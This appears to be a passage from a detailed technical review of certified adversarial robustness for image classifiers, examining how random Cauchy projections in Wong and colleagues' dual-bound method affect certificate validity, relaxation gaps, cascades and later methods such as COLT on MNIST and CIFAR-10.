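The distribution of the estimate is close to normal with 50 or 100 vectors but only roughly normal with 10. For odd r, the median's error is symmetric when expressed as a factor, so an estimate of twice the true norm (an error of +100%) is as likely as an estimate of half of it (−50%). With 11 vectors, about 7% of estimates are more than twice the true norm and another 7% are less than half of it. With 51 vectors, about 15% are more than 1.25 times the true norm and another 15% are less than 0.8 times.

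A single layer can't show how errors accumulate, because it has no earlier slopes that could be wrong and no earlier crossing units. A histogram over its units also doesn't show whether their errors are correlated. Computing J with and without projection for the same weights and images would measure the gap directly. This is feasible for the small MNIST network, where the exact bound fits in memory.

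Comparing robust errors from different papers doesn't reliably show how far the projected bound is from the exact one. For the large MNIST network at radius 0.1, Wong and colleagues report a robust error of 3.67%, while Tjeng and colleagues list 4.45% for the dual bound. The ordinary test error, which doesn't depend on any bound, also differs between the papers (1.08% and 1.19%). The two papers therefore probably tested different weights, so the difference between 3.67% and 4.45% can't be taken as projection error.

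### The relaxation gap in trained networks

More evidence exists on the other two losses, because exact solvers can find the true worst case for some of these networks. Tjeng and colleagues write each crossing unit as a set of linear constraints with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ ua, z ≤ ẑ − ℓ(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces z = 0, and setting a = 1 forces z = ẑ, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly when a must be 0 or 1. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle of the linear relaxation. The relaxation gap therefore comes from allowing fractional values of a. A mixed-integer solver rules these out by branching. It tries a = 0 and a = 1 for one unit after another and discards the branches that cannot contain the minimum.

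The table compares the exact error with the robust error from the dual bound. Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver after 20 minutes per image, so the table gives the exact error as a range when some images remained undecided.

| Network and radius | Exact error under attack | Robust error from the dual bound | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, 0.1 | 4.38% | 5.82% | 1.4 |
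| MNIST, small, 0.2 | 10.68% | 17.50% | 6.8 |
| MNIST, small, 0.3 | 25.79% | 35.03% | 9.2 |
| MNIST, small, 0.4 | 48.98% | 62.49% | 13.5 |
| MNIST, large, 0.1 | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% | 1.7 |
| MNIST, large, 0.3 | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% | 17.8–17.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small, 2/255 | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% | 3.4–3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% | 0.9–1.2 |

The last four networks come from the work on random projections. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the dual bound wrongly withholds a certificate from fewer than 2 images in 100. At radius 0.3, the figure is 9 in 100 for the small network and about 18 in 100 for the large one. These differences include both the relaxation gap and the slope loss, but slightly overstate their combined effect because the exact solver restricted perturbed pixels to values between 0 and 1, while the dual bound also covers impossible values outside that range.

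For the small MNIST network at radius 0.1, the exact solver settled more than 95% of the test images without branching. The hardest image took 1,387 branches, and the average time was 3.5 seconds per image. Good activation bounds and the linear relaxation are evidently enough to settle most images for a network trained this way.

The first section cited the radius 0.1 results from Salman and colleagues' comparison of the fixed slope with the full linear program. That comparison also includes errors computed with Tjeng and colleagues' solver, so it separates the relaxation gap from the slope loss. All rows of the next table are for the same small MNIST architecture.

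| Training and radius | Exact error under attack | Linear program solved in full | Fixed-slope bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual bound, 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Dual bound, 0.2 | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Dual bound, 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| Dual bound, 0.4 | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |
| Adversarial examples, 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |

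For the networks trained with the dual bound, the relaxation gap accounts for 2.8 points of robust error at radius 0.1 and about 1 point or less at larger radii. The slope loss, which includes the effect of the looser activation bounds that the fixed slope produces, grows from 1.1 points to between 4 and 7 over the same radii. For the network trained on adversarial examples, the relaxation gap is at least 27 points and the slope loss is about 10. Training with the bound therefore reduces both losses, but it reduces the relaxation gap far more.

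Wong and Kolter's own tests are consistent with this. They solved the linear program for the MNIST network and plotted its optimum against J. The two were very close after training with the bound, and much further apart for a randomly initialised network and an ordinarily trained one. They also compared the robust error with the error under a simple one-step attack, using a network with one hidden layer of 500 units that recognises human activities from smartphone sensors. At five radii from 0.05 to 1, the two errors differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the relaxation gap and the slope loss together can't account for more than that. This is a favourable case, because the activation bounds of a single hidden layer are exact.

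A verifier can reduce the slope loss, but not the relaxation gap, by choosing better α's. Salman and colleagues prove that the optimum of the linear program limits every method that relaxes each ReLU separately, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. The limit holds even for methods that start from the dual of the unrelaxed problem, because that dual has the same optimal value as the linear program. In their experiments, which took more than 22 years of processor time, the full linear program still left most of the gap open for networks trained without the bound.

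Passing the barrier requires branching or a relaxation that covers more than a single ReLU's input and output at a time. Anderson and colleagues proposed a tighter relaxation that covers a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* develops dual solvers for this relaxation that run faster or use less memory. It tests them alone and within complete verifiers, which branch until they reach an answer.

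### Comparing the projection error with the relaxation gap

The two kinds of loss are easiest to compare as factors on the certifiable radius. In a network with few crossing units, an error in the input norm changes the largest certifiable radius by about the same factor. This factor is typically up to 1.25 in either direction with 50 random vectors, and about 1.6 with 10.

Salman and colleagues searched for the largest certifiable radius on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images and compared it with the smallest perturbation that projected gradient descent needed to change the class. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack needed a radius 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified one. For MNIST networks trained with the dual bound, the factor was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10 it was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. These factors may be partly due to the attack missing closer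 adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues removed this uncertainty by using an exact solver to compute the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. For small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the best certified radius was less than half that distance.

For networks trained without the bound, the projection error with 50 vectors is therefore small compared with the relaxation error. For MNIST networks trained with the bound, the two errors are similar in size, and with 10 vectors the projection error is probably larger. These factors describe the error in a single norm, before any error accumulates through the layers.

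The relaxation can only remove certificates, so its effect on the robust error adds up over the images in a test set. Projection errors remove some certificates and add others that the exact bound would not give, and these changes partly cancel in the total. A robust error computed with random vectors could therefore be close to the one from the exact bound even if many individual certificates differ.

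## Whether a projected bound is still a guarantee

Changing one constant in the two-input example is enough to produce a false certificate. If the output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.58 instead of h₁ − h₂ + 0.7, with the same input (0.2, 0.1) and perturbation radius 0.2, the margin at the unperturbed input is 0.38. At (0.4, 0.3), a corner of the allowed square, the margin is 0.1 − 0.7 + 0.58 = −0.02, so an attack exists and no valid method can certify this input. The exact bound J is −0.0575, so it correctly gives no certificate.

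The projected bound uses an estimate in place of the true input norm of 1.75. The output interval is now centred at 0.43, and the relaxation contributes 0.1375 to its half-width. The bound is therefore positive when 0.2 times the estimated norm is less than 0.43 − 0.1375 = 0.2925, that is, when the estimate is below 1.4625. An estimate more than about 16.4% too low therefore certifies an input that an attacker can break.

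Such underestimates are common. The absolute value of one dot product falls below 1.4625 with probability (2/π) arctan(1.4625/1.75), or 44.3%, and the median of 51 falls below it if at least 26 of them do. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| Random vectors | Probability of a false certificate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 35% |
| 51 | 21% |
| 201 | 5% |
| 1,001 | 0.015% |

With the 50 vectors that Wong and colleagues normally use, about one draw in five gives a false certificate. Estimating the relaxation term from its own random vectors, as their algorithm does, hardly changes this figure.

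The projected bound can certify a robust input that the exact bound fails to certify. Suppose the constant is 0.62, the true worst-case margin is 0.02 and J is −0.0175. The projected bound then certifies the input in about 41% of draws, and the input is robust, although nothing has proved it. A certificate can be false only if an attack can change the input's classification. For Wong and Kolter's MNIST network at radius 0.1, an exact solver found an error of 4.38% under attack, and the network misclassified 1.80% of the images without any attack, so fewer than 3% of the test images are at risk of a false certificate. But someone relying on a single image's certificate cannot tell whether it is false without computing the exact bound or finding an attack.

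These probabilities also assume that the random vectors are drawn once per input, after the input is known. Someone who runs the test on the example three times and accepts any success will certify it about half the time. An attacker who knows the vectors in advance could search for inputs whose estimated norms are too low.

Computing the final norms exactly, without random projections, prevents the false certificate in the example. Once the activation bounds are known, one backward run of the dual network computes J exactly for one margin, so a digit classifier needs only nine backward runs. This is enough in the example because its activation bounds are exact. In a deeper network, the estimated activation bounds can still produce false certificates.

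### The reviewer's objection

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper by Wong and colleagues and published the reviews. One reviewer objected that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound, because with some probability it exceeds the quantity it is supposed to bound. The reviewer wanted the introduction to call the certification statistical and suggested a new title, "Scaling adversarial defenses with statistical guarantees". The reviewer did not think the high-probability certificate in the appendix justified the word "provable".

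The same reviewer asked for a comparison with a method that uses extreme value theory to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. That method already worked on deep ImageNet classifiers, and the reviewer considered both methods statistical estimates of the same kind. They differ, however, because a projected norm estimates a quantity that a program can compute exactly given enough time, and the estimate's error has a known distribution.

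Wong and colleagues base their answer on this difference. They kept their title and call the median "a good heuristic for training". At test time, they write, the bound "can be computed exactly" because the program no longer has to store gradients. The argument is sound because J is a valid lower bound for any weights, regardless of how they were trained. A poor estimate may spoil a training step, but it cannot invalidate a bound later computed exactly for the finished network.

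After reading the reply, the reviewer agreed that the geometric mean estimator was unnecessary at test time, but still wanted the final version to stress that the guarantee was probabilistic, and added that the certificates covered training data instead of test data. If the test bounds are exact, the reverse is true. The test images have real certificates, and the random estimates concern training images, which don't need certificates. The objection would be correct if the published robust errors had been computed with random vectors.

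### How the published errors were computed

Wong and colleagues don't make clear whether their reported robust errors use exact bounds or median estimates. They write that exact computation is possible at test time but don't say they did it. They also state that all results use 50 random vectors unless otherwise noted, without distinguishing training from testing. But they describe the robust error as an upper bound on the error under any attack within the radius, which the median cannot provide. Wong repeats these statements in the thesis without clarifying them.

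The software's documentation, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, lists a function for exact evaluation when a single example does not fit in memory. The function handles one example at a time and divides the work between processors. Its existence and the description of the robust error as an upper bound make exact evaluation the more likely reading, but neither the paper nor the thesis confirms it.

Exact evaluation was feasible even for the largest CIFAR-10 network in the paper, a residual network with 107,496 hidden units, including 16,384 in each of its widest layers. The exact bound passes 3,072 vectors through the network for the input alone. Training must keep the vectors' values at every layer to compute the gradient, which takes about 1.3 gigabytes per image and 66 gigabytes for a minibatch of 50. Testing needs only the values at the current layer and a copy for the skip connection, and the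 largest matrix takes about 0.2 gigabytes. The crossing units add to both figures.

A program can reduce memory further by sending the identity matrix through in batches of rows and adding up the absolute values as it goes. This takes longer if it has to repeat the earlier layers, but a test set needs only one evaluation. For CIFAR-10, that means computing bounds for 10,000 images, compared with 3 million over 60 epochs of training.

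Tjeng and colleagues used an exact solver to test four of the networks from the work on random projections, and their results don't depend on how Wong and colleagues evaluated those networks. The solver uses no random vectors, so its upper bounds on the error under attack are real guarantees for the weights tested.

Wong and colleagues restrict the claim of linear scaling to training. An exact certificate for a photograph with 150,528 coordinates still takes at least that many vectors, no matter how the network was trained. For networks too large for exact evaluation, they offer a certificate that holds with high probability.

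### A certificate with a chosen failure probability

The construction in their appendix uses the geometric mean instead of the median. Let g be the geometric mean of r absolute dot products, and let d be the norm it estimates. The tail bound described earlier limits the probability that g falls below (1 − η)d to

exp(−rη²/G),

where G depends on η. In all other cases, dividing g by 1 − η gives a number at least as large as the true norm:

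d ≤ g/(1 − η).

The program uses this inflated estimate for all N norms and sums of absolute values, and each estimate is too small with probability at most δ/N. By the union bound and the layer-by-layer argument of the previous section, the final bound lies below the true worst-case margin with probability at least 1 − δ.

Wong and colleagues instead claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inflated bound is no more favourable than the exact bound J. This doesn't follow, because wider activation bounds can raise J, as the previous section showed. The certificate doesn't depend on that claim, since it only has to stay below the network's true worst case.

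The failure probability δ applies to each image separately. With δ = 0.01, at most 1% of the bounds on a test set are invalid on average, and adding one percentage point to the robust error could account for them. For all 10,000 bounds to be valid at once with 99% probability, δ must be 0.000001 per image, which requires about 69% more random vectors for the MNIST network at the same η. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier by testing noisy copies of an input, also allows a small failure probability.

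To reduce the failure probability for each norm to δ/N, Wong and colleagues compute m independent geometric means and keep the largest. The largest is too small only if all m are, so each one can be allowed to fail with probability (δ/N)^(1/m).

### Checking the MNIST example

Wong and colleagues calculate the certificate for the small MNIST network with N = 6,572, δ = 0.01 and m = 10. Each norm estimate may then fail with probability 0.01/6,572, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and each of its ten geometric means may fail with probability 0.26. They propose r = 200 and η = 0.22.

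The count of norms is wrong, but the error is harmless because N = 6,572 is more cautious than necessary. The count includes 3,136 norms for the first hidden layer, which need no estimate, and omits 36 for the nine margins, which need four each (one for the input and one for each hidden layer). The correct total is 3,472.

The choice of r and η is also more cautious than necessary. For r = 200 and η = 0.22, the tail bound gives 0.083, below the permitted 0.26. About 108 vectors per geometric mean would be enough. With 200, the failure probability for the whole image is at most about one in ten million, compared with the intended one in a hundred.

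The larger problem is computation. Computing ten geometric means, each over 200 values, takes 2,000 random vectors at the input, whereas the exact norm takes 784. Another 2,000 start at each of the three hidden layers, so about 8,000 vectors reach the logits. The exact bound takes 5,588 if every unit crosses, and about 905 with the number of crossing units measured after training. The high-probability certificate therefore requires more work than the exact one and gives a weaker result.

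Repeating the estimate doesn't help either. If all m geometric means fail independently, the tail bound for their maximum is

(exp(−rη²/G))ᵐ = exp(−mrη²/G),

which is also the bound for one geometric mean of mr values. The maximum is looser in practice. With r = 200, the largest of ten geometric means is typically 19% above the true norm, and dividing by 0.78 brings the inflated estimate to about 1.5 times the norm. A single geometric mean of 2,000 values, divided by the same 0.78, typically gives 1.28 times the norm.

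For fixed r, δ/N has no lower limit, although Wong and colleagues introduced the repetition because they believed that keeping η below 1 imposed one. A geometric mean of Cauchy values is positive with probability 1, so dividing it by a small enough number makes the chance of an underestimate as small as desired. The tail bound confirms this, because G tends to zero as η approaches 1 and the exponent rη²/G grows without limit. The simpler bound in the preprint by Li and colleagues, exp(−rη²/(8(1 + η))), does have a limit, since it cannot go below exp(−r/16). For r = 200 this limit is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, just above the 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ that the MNIST example needs. The simpler bound may be the source of the mistaken belief, although the appendix uses the sharper one.

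The inflation grows as r shrinks. The table shows the inflation factor, 1/(1 − η), that one geometric mean needs to keep its failure probability at or below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

| Random vectors r | Inflation factor |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21 |
| 50 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 1.8 |
| 784 | 1.34 |
| 2,000 | 1.20 |

If few units cross zero, the inflation has an effect like that of a larger perturbation radius. An image that the exact bound certifies up to radius 0.1 would typically receive a high-probability certificate up to about 0.083 with 2,000 random vectors, but only up to 0.03 with 50. The exact calculation uses 784 vectors and needs no inflation.

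Ranking the absolute dot products gives an even simpler certificate. Each one lies below the true norm with probability one half, so the 134th smallest of 200 falls below the true norm only if at least 134 of them do, which has probability about one in a million. This value is typically 1.73 times the true norm, slightly tighter than the factor of 1.8 from the geometric mean. The method needs no special tail bound, only that the random vectors be independent of the vector whose norm they estimate.

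### When the random vectors are no longer independent

Li and colleagues derive their tail bounds for vectors that are fixed before the random matrix R is drawn. Beyond the second hidden layer, the algorithm doesn't meet this requirement, because it passes its random vectors through slopes that it computed from those same vectors. The bounds therefore don't apply to the column v whose norm the algorithm estimates there. A union bound doesn't fix this, since it needs a valid failure probability for each estimate.

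The dependence can bias the next layer's estimate through the slopes. Suppose two units in the second hidden layer both have a true activation interval of [−0.5, 1.5], and so a slope of 0.75, but the random vectors underestimate the half-width of one by 20% and overestimate that of the other by 20%. The intervals become [−0.3, 1.3] and [−0.7, 1.7], and the slopes become 0.81 and 0.71. The next layer then gives more weight to the column whose norm these same random vectors underestimate, which tends to make the next estimate too low as well. If the intervals are centred below zero, the effect reverses. For a true interval of [−1.5, 0.5], the underestimated unit gets a slope of 0.19 and the overestimated one 0.29. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the network, and Wong and colleagues do not measure its size.

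In the worst case, the dependence of v on R could make an estimate worthless. If more than r coefficients of v could vary freely in response to R, some nonzero choice would make all r dot products zero. Real slopes are much more constrained because they lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the random vectors only through a few summary values per unit. The actual bias is therefore probably far smaller, but the stated probability of 1 − δ has not been proved.

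As written, the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer. The activation bounds of such a network are exact, so backward runs can compute its margins exactly without random vectors. Using backward runs for the margins extends the proof to two hidden layers, because only the second layer's activation bounds then need estimates. The proof still doesn't cover the MNIST example, which has three hidden layers.

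Drawing fresh random vectors for each layer's bound, both at the input and at every earlier hidden layer, would restore independence and complete the proof. The test must also use different random vectors from training, since the trained weights depend on the training vectors.

For a network with L layers, counting the input, sending each new set through all the earlier layers takes

r((L + 1)L(L − 1)/6 − 1)

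multiplications of a random vector by a layer's weights, compared with rL(L − 1)/2 when the program reuses its vectors. For the small MNIST network, with L = 5, the number rises from 10r to 19r. At L = 10 it rises from 45r to 164r. The work grows with the cube of the depth instead of the square.

Most of this increase is avoidable. As described in the section on the algorithm, one set of vectors can collect the input norm and all the relaxation terms, so a single estimate gives the whole half-width. With a fresh set for every layer, the total is r(L(L − 1)/2 − 1), or 9r at L = 5 and 44r at L = 10, slightly less than the published algorithm needs without independence. Combining the terms also reduces the number of estimates for the small MNIST network to 1,568 + 100 + 9 = 1,677.

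Even so, an inflation factor of 1.2 would take about 1,800 vectors per layer on MNIST, more than twice the 784 of the exact input calculation. The repaired certificate would take less work than the exact one only on much larger inputs. For photographs with 150,528 coordinates and a network with L = 10 and ten million units, the same factor and a 1% failure probability require about 3,100 vectors per layer, or 136,000 multiplications in all. That is about a tenth of the 1.35 million that the exact bound needs for the input alone. However, each estimated half-width would typically be 20% too large, which would loosen the bounds of every later layer.

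## What networks trained with projected bounds achieve

Training can work without a valid bound, as long as the gradients lead to weights for which a good certificate exists. Only experiments can show whether noisy norms provide such gradients, and most of the evidence comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2018. They probably used exact bounds to evaluate the finished networks, although they never confirm this. Later methods have scored higher, so these results are now of interest mainly for what they show about the projection.

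### Exact and projected training on the same network

Wong and colleagues call MNIST the only one of their data sets on which exact training is trivial. They trained the small MNIST network with exact bounds and again with 50 random vectors, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations.

| Perturbation | Robust error, exact | Robust error, projected | Standard error, exact | Standard error, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
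| ℓ∞, radius 0.1 | 4.48% | 4.99% | 1.26% | 1.37% |
| ℓ2, radius 1.58 | 56.48% | 56.32% | 11.86% | 13.11% |

(The standard error is the share of unperturbed test images that the network misclassifies.)

For ℓ∞ perturbations, projected training increased the robust error by 51 of the 10,000 test images, a relative increase of about 11%. For ℓ2 perturbations, the robust error hardly changed, but the network misclassified 125 more unperturbed images. The input norm is also easier to estimate by projection in the ℓ2 case, because Gaussian estimates have less than half the spread of Cauchy estimates.

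Wong and colleagues report one figure per setting and no variation between repeated runs. If the two ℓ∞ networks made their errors independently, the choice of test images alone would give the 0.51-point difference a standard deviation of 0.30 points, so the result suggests a small loss but does not prove one. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, also observed "a small decrease in performance" when they used projections on networks small enough for exact bounds, but they gave no figure. They therefore used exact bounds for their MNIST experiments and 50 random vectors only for CIFAR-10.

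In their introduction, Wong and colleagues write that projections allow training with "no degradation in performance from the previous work", but in their list of contributions they write of "minimal degradation in accuracy". The first statement is literally true, since Wong and Kolter's earlier network had a robust error of 5.82%. But exact training of the same architecture now gave 4.48%, so the improvement must come from other changes in training, or from chance. Using projections lost more than a third of that improvement. Such scores depend heavily on the training settings. In the new runs, the perturbation radius rose from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 20 epochs, after which the learning rate halved every 10 epochs until epoch 60.

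### How many random vectors training needs

Wong and colleagues also trained the small MNIST network with several projection dimensions and plotted its robust error after each epoch. Using far fewer vectors had no significant effect on the test error, and they call the result with 10 vectors comparable to exact training. They don't state the final error for r = 10, so the difference from exact training could be as large as the half point at r = 50.

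With 10 vectors, an epoch took less than a minute on one GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card and used less than 700 megabytes of memory. With 50 vectors, it took 74 seconds. Exact training took Wong and Kolter about three minutes per epoch on an older card. For a network this small, the projection saves more memory than time.

Ten vectors would be far too few for a certificate, but training spreads the random errors over 72,000 steps (1,200 minibatches in each of 60 epochs).

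The gap between training error and test error was smaller with projections. Wong and colleagues say this is because the projections "force the model to generalize over higher variance", but they did not test this. A plausible mechanism is that training with projections penalises large norms in J more than exact training does. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the values −J, so random errors in J raise the average loss even when they average to zero. The increase is roughly proportional to the variance of the errors, which grows with the square of the norms. This penalty could reduce overfitting and explain the slightly higher error on unperturbed images.

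The smaller gap could also be an artefact of measurement. If the training errors were computed with random vectors and the test errors with exact bounds, the median's upward bias raises only the training error, which narrows the gap. With 11 vectors, this bias averages 12% per norm. Evaluating the finished networks on the training images with exact bounds would show which explanation is right. At r = 50, the test error was no lower than with exact training, despite the smaller gap.

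### What larger networks gained

Projections let Wong and colleagues train networks with up to 107,496 hidden units, 22 times as many as in Wong and Kolter's MNIST network. Their large network has two convolutional layers of 32 filters, then two of 64, then two fully connected layers of 512 units each. Their residual network has four blocks, with 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters. The first table gives the size and training time of the CIFAR-10 versions, and the second gives their errors.

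| Network | Hidden units | Parameters | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 214,918 | 48 |
| Large | 62,464 | 2,466,858 | 466 |
| Residual | 107,496 | 4,214,850 | 1,685 |

| Network | Robust error, 2/255 | Standard error, 2/255 | Robust error, 8/255 | Standard error, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 52.75% | 38.91% | 79.25% | 72.24% |
| Large | 46.59% | 31.28% | 83.43% | 80.56% |
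| Residual | 46.11% | 31.72% | 78.22% | 71.33% |

Training for 60 epochs took 48 minutes for the small network and 28 hours for the residual one. The large network has ten times as many hidden units as the small one and took 9.7 times as long per epoch, so training time grew almost linearly with the number of units. The residual network has 1.7 times as many units as the large one but took 3.6 times as long. Its greater depth probably accounts for much of the difference, since the algorithm's work grows with the square of the depth.

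At radius 2/255, the best verified robust error before this work was 80%, reported by Dvijotham and colleagues, whose method at the time only verified existing networks and did not train them to be certifiable. The small network lowered the error to 52.75%. Training with the bound therefore accounts for about 27 of the 34 points gained, and network size for the other 7. Nearly all of those 7 points came from using the large network, and the residual network improved on it by only half a point.

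At radius 8/255, larger networks did not reliably lower the robust error. The large network's error was 4.2 points higher than the small network's, and the residual network's was 1.0 point lower. Size also had mixed effects on MNIST, where the large network reduced the robust error from 4.99% to 3.67% at radius 0.1 but raised it from 43.10% to 45.66% at radius 0.3.

Wong and colleagues blame the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, which acts as a penalty on the weights during training. The penalty grows with the radius and is usually strong enough to make many filters exactly zero, which leaves much of a large network unused. Even the best network at 8/255 misclassified 71% of the unperturbed images, while random guessing among ten classes would misclassify 90%. The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues found nearly the same robust error for the residual network, so loose bounds are not the main reason that error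 is high.

In a footnote, Wong and colleagues acknowledge the irony that their paper on scaling stops at CIFAR-10. They were more interested in how the method scales than in large data sets, and they say they had not yet reached ImageNet.

Wong and colleagues published their code and trained weights, so others could check some of these results. For the small network at 2/255 and the residual network at 8/255, Tjeng and colleagues list dual-bound errors less than one point above the published ones. The results for the large MNIST network are less certain. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / locuslab/convex_adversarial issues and pull requests* lists a user's report that the file for this network appeared to contain the small architecture. The published figures for the large network also disagree, possibly because the weights were later replaced.

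### Width and depth

In a separate experiment on MNIST at radius 0.1, Wong and colleagues varied width and depth one at a time. The wide networks have two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The deep networks have as many convolutional layers with 8 filters as with 16.

| Network | Robust error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: 4 and 8 filters, 128 units | 6.51% | 2.27% |
| Wide: 8 and 16 filters, 256 units | 5.46% | 1.55% |
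| Wide: 16 and 32 filters, 512 units | 4.94% | 1.33% |
| Wide: 32 and 64 filters, 1,024 units | 4.79% | 1.32% |
| Wide: 64 and 128 filters, 2,048 units | 5.27% | 1.36% |
| Deep: 2 convolutional layers | 5.28% | 1.78% |
| Deep: 4 convolutional layers | 4.37% | 1.28% |
| Deep: 6 convolutional layers | 4.20% | 1.15% |

Each doubling of the width helped less than the one before, and the last one made the network worse. Wong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but they report no training errors to confirm it. The decline amounts to 48 test images, about the same as the difference between exact and projected training, and could be partly due to chance.

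Depth helped more than width. The network with six convolutional layers had at most 16 filters per layer, yet its robust error was lower than that of any of the wide networks. At this depth, the benefit of the extra layers evidently outweighed any harm to training from estimation errors, which pass through more layers in a deep network.

### Cascades

Cascades, which are sequences of networks, reached robust errors of 3.1% on MNIST at radius 0.1 and 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, lower than any single network. These are the figures in the paper's abstract. Wong and colleagues train the first network on all the training images, remove the images it certifies, train the second network on the rest, and so on. At test time, the first network that can certify its own answer decides the class. If none can, the cascade gives no certificate.

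| Data set, radius and network | Robust error, single | Robust error, cascade | Standard error, single | Standard error, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, small | 4.99% | 3.13% | 1.37% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, 0.1, large | 3.67% | 3.42% | 1.08% | 3.18% |
| MNIST, 0.3, small | 43.10% | 33.64% | 14.87% | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, small | 52.75% | 39.35% | 38.91% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, residual | 46.11% | 36.41% | 31.72% | 35.93% |
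| CIFAR-10, 8/255, residual | 78.22% | 70.95% | 71.33% | 70.77% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the cascade improved the residual network by 9.7 points, more than the 6.6 points gained by moving from the small network to the residual one. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a cascade of small networks beat a cascade of large ones. But cascades raised standard error in most cases, and more than doubled it on MNIST at radius 0.3.

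These gains do not come from the projection. In the ℓ2 experiments on MNIST, a cascade lowered the robust error from 56.48% to 24.42% with exact training and from 56.32% to 25.34% with projected training. The exact cascade's error was about one percentage point lower, although the single networks had been almost equal.

Cascades, unlike single networks, can also certify an output that an attacker can still change. Suppose the input is one number, the perturbation radius is 1, and the first network outputs A for positive inputs and B for all others. The second network always outputs B. At x = 1.5 the first network certifies A, because every number from 0.5 to 2.5 is positive. If an attacker changes the input to 0.5, the first network still outputs A but can't certify it, because the range around 0.5 includes negative numbers. The cascade then uses the second network, which certifies B.

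The attacker has changed the cascade's answer with a perturbation inside the radius, even though the cascade had certified the original input. The cascade's robust error is therefore not an upper bound on its error under attack, although Wong and colleagues describe all their robust errors that way. The problem could arise on real images because the later networks train only on images that the earlier ones failed to certify, so they may certify wrong answers near images that the first network handles well. Wong and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. The problem doesn't affect their single-network results.

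### Training against particular mistakes

Because the projection changes only how a program computes J, it also works with other loss functions. Zhang and Evans used it to protect a classifier against some confusions more than others. A bank, for example, may worry more about a forger turning a small digit into a large one than the reverse. Zhang and Evans give each pair of true class and target class a weight based on how harmful that confusion would be, and add to the ordinary loss a penalty on −J that counts each pair in proportion to its weight.

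They trained the large CIFAR-10 architecture with 50 random vectors at radius 2/255. Their baseline, trained against all confusions equally, misclassified 31.80% of the unperturbed test images, close to the 31.28% of Wong and colleagues. It could not be certified against a change from frog to bird for 19.90% of the frogs. Training against that one confusion lowered the figure to 1.20%. For dogs and all nine possible target classes together, the figure fell from 57.20% to 28.90%. The error on unperturbed images also fell in every CIFAR-10 task they report.

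These gains come from giving up certificates that Zhang and Evans did not need, but the gains do show that gradients from 50 random vectors are accurate enough to focus training on a single pair of classes.

### Cauchy projections in COLT and its successors

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) combines certification with adversarial training in a method called COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). COLT begins with attacks on the input images. In each later stage, it freezes the first layers of the network and encloses everything they can output in a convex region. It then searches this region for points that the remaining layers misclassify and trains those layers on them.

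The region is a zonotope, the set of all points a + Ae where a is a centre, A is a matrix and the entries of e range freely from −1 to 1. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, write out the calculation for MAAR, their extension of COLT. A layer with weights W and biases b turns a into Wa + b and A into WA. A crossing ReLU multiplies its entry of a and its row of A by the slope u/(u − ℓ), raises the centre by −uℓ/(2(u − ℓ)), and adds a column to A with that same number in the unit's row. (The printed formula omits the shift of the centre, without which the zonotope would miss part of the ReLU's graph.)

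A unit's activation bounds are its centre plus and minus the ℓ1 norm of its row of A. These are the fixed-slope bounds in another notation. In the two-input network of the first section, the output's row is (−0.05, −0.3, 0.09375, −0.04375), and its absolute values sum to 0.4875, the half-width found earlier.

Xu and colleagues estimate the norm by multiplying A by random Cauchy vectors and taking the median. Their formula already uses a single median for the whole half-width and limits pixel ranges to values between 0 and 1, which are two of the improvements suggested earlier for the algorithm of Wong and colleagues.

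De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) explain in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* that COLT uses the estimated bounds to determine the shape of the zonotope and to compute a penalty of −ℓu for each crossing unit of the next layer. This product is the area of the strip around the ReLU, so the penalty encourages tight relaxations.

Random errors can make the region too small or too large during training, but they don't affect the certificates, because certification doesn't use random vectors. To certify an image, Xu and colleagues follow COLT and try linear relaxations first. If these fail, they encode part of the network as a mixed-integer program with up to 50 binary variables for the last convolutional layer.

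The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate, so it equals 100% minus the robust error.

| Training method | Source of the figures | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected dual bound, residual network | Wong and colleagues | 68.3% | 53.9% |
| COLT | Balunovic and Vechev | 78.4% | 60.5% |
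| COLT, repeated | Xu and colleagues | 80.0% | 58.6% |
| MAAR | Xu and colleagues | 77.7% | 62.8% |
| COLT, rewritten | De Palma and colleagues | 78.4% | 61.9% |
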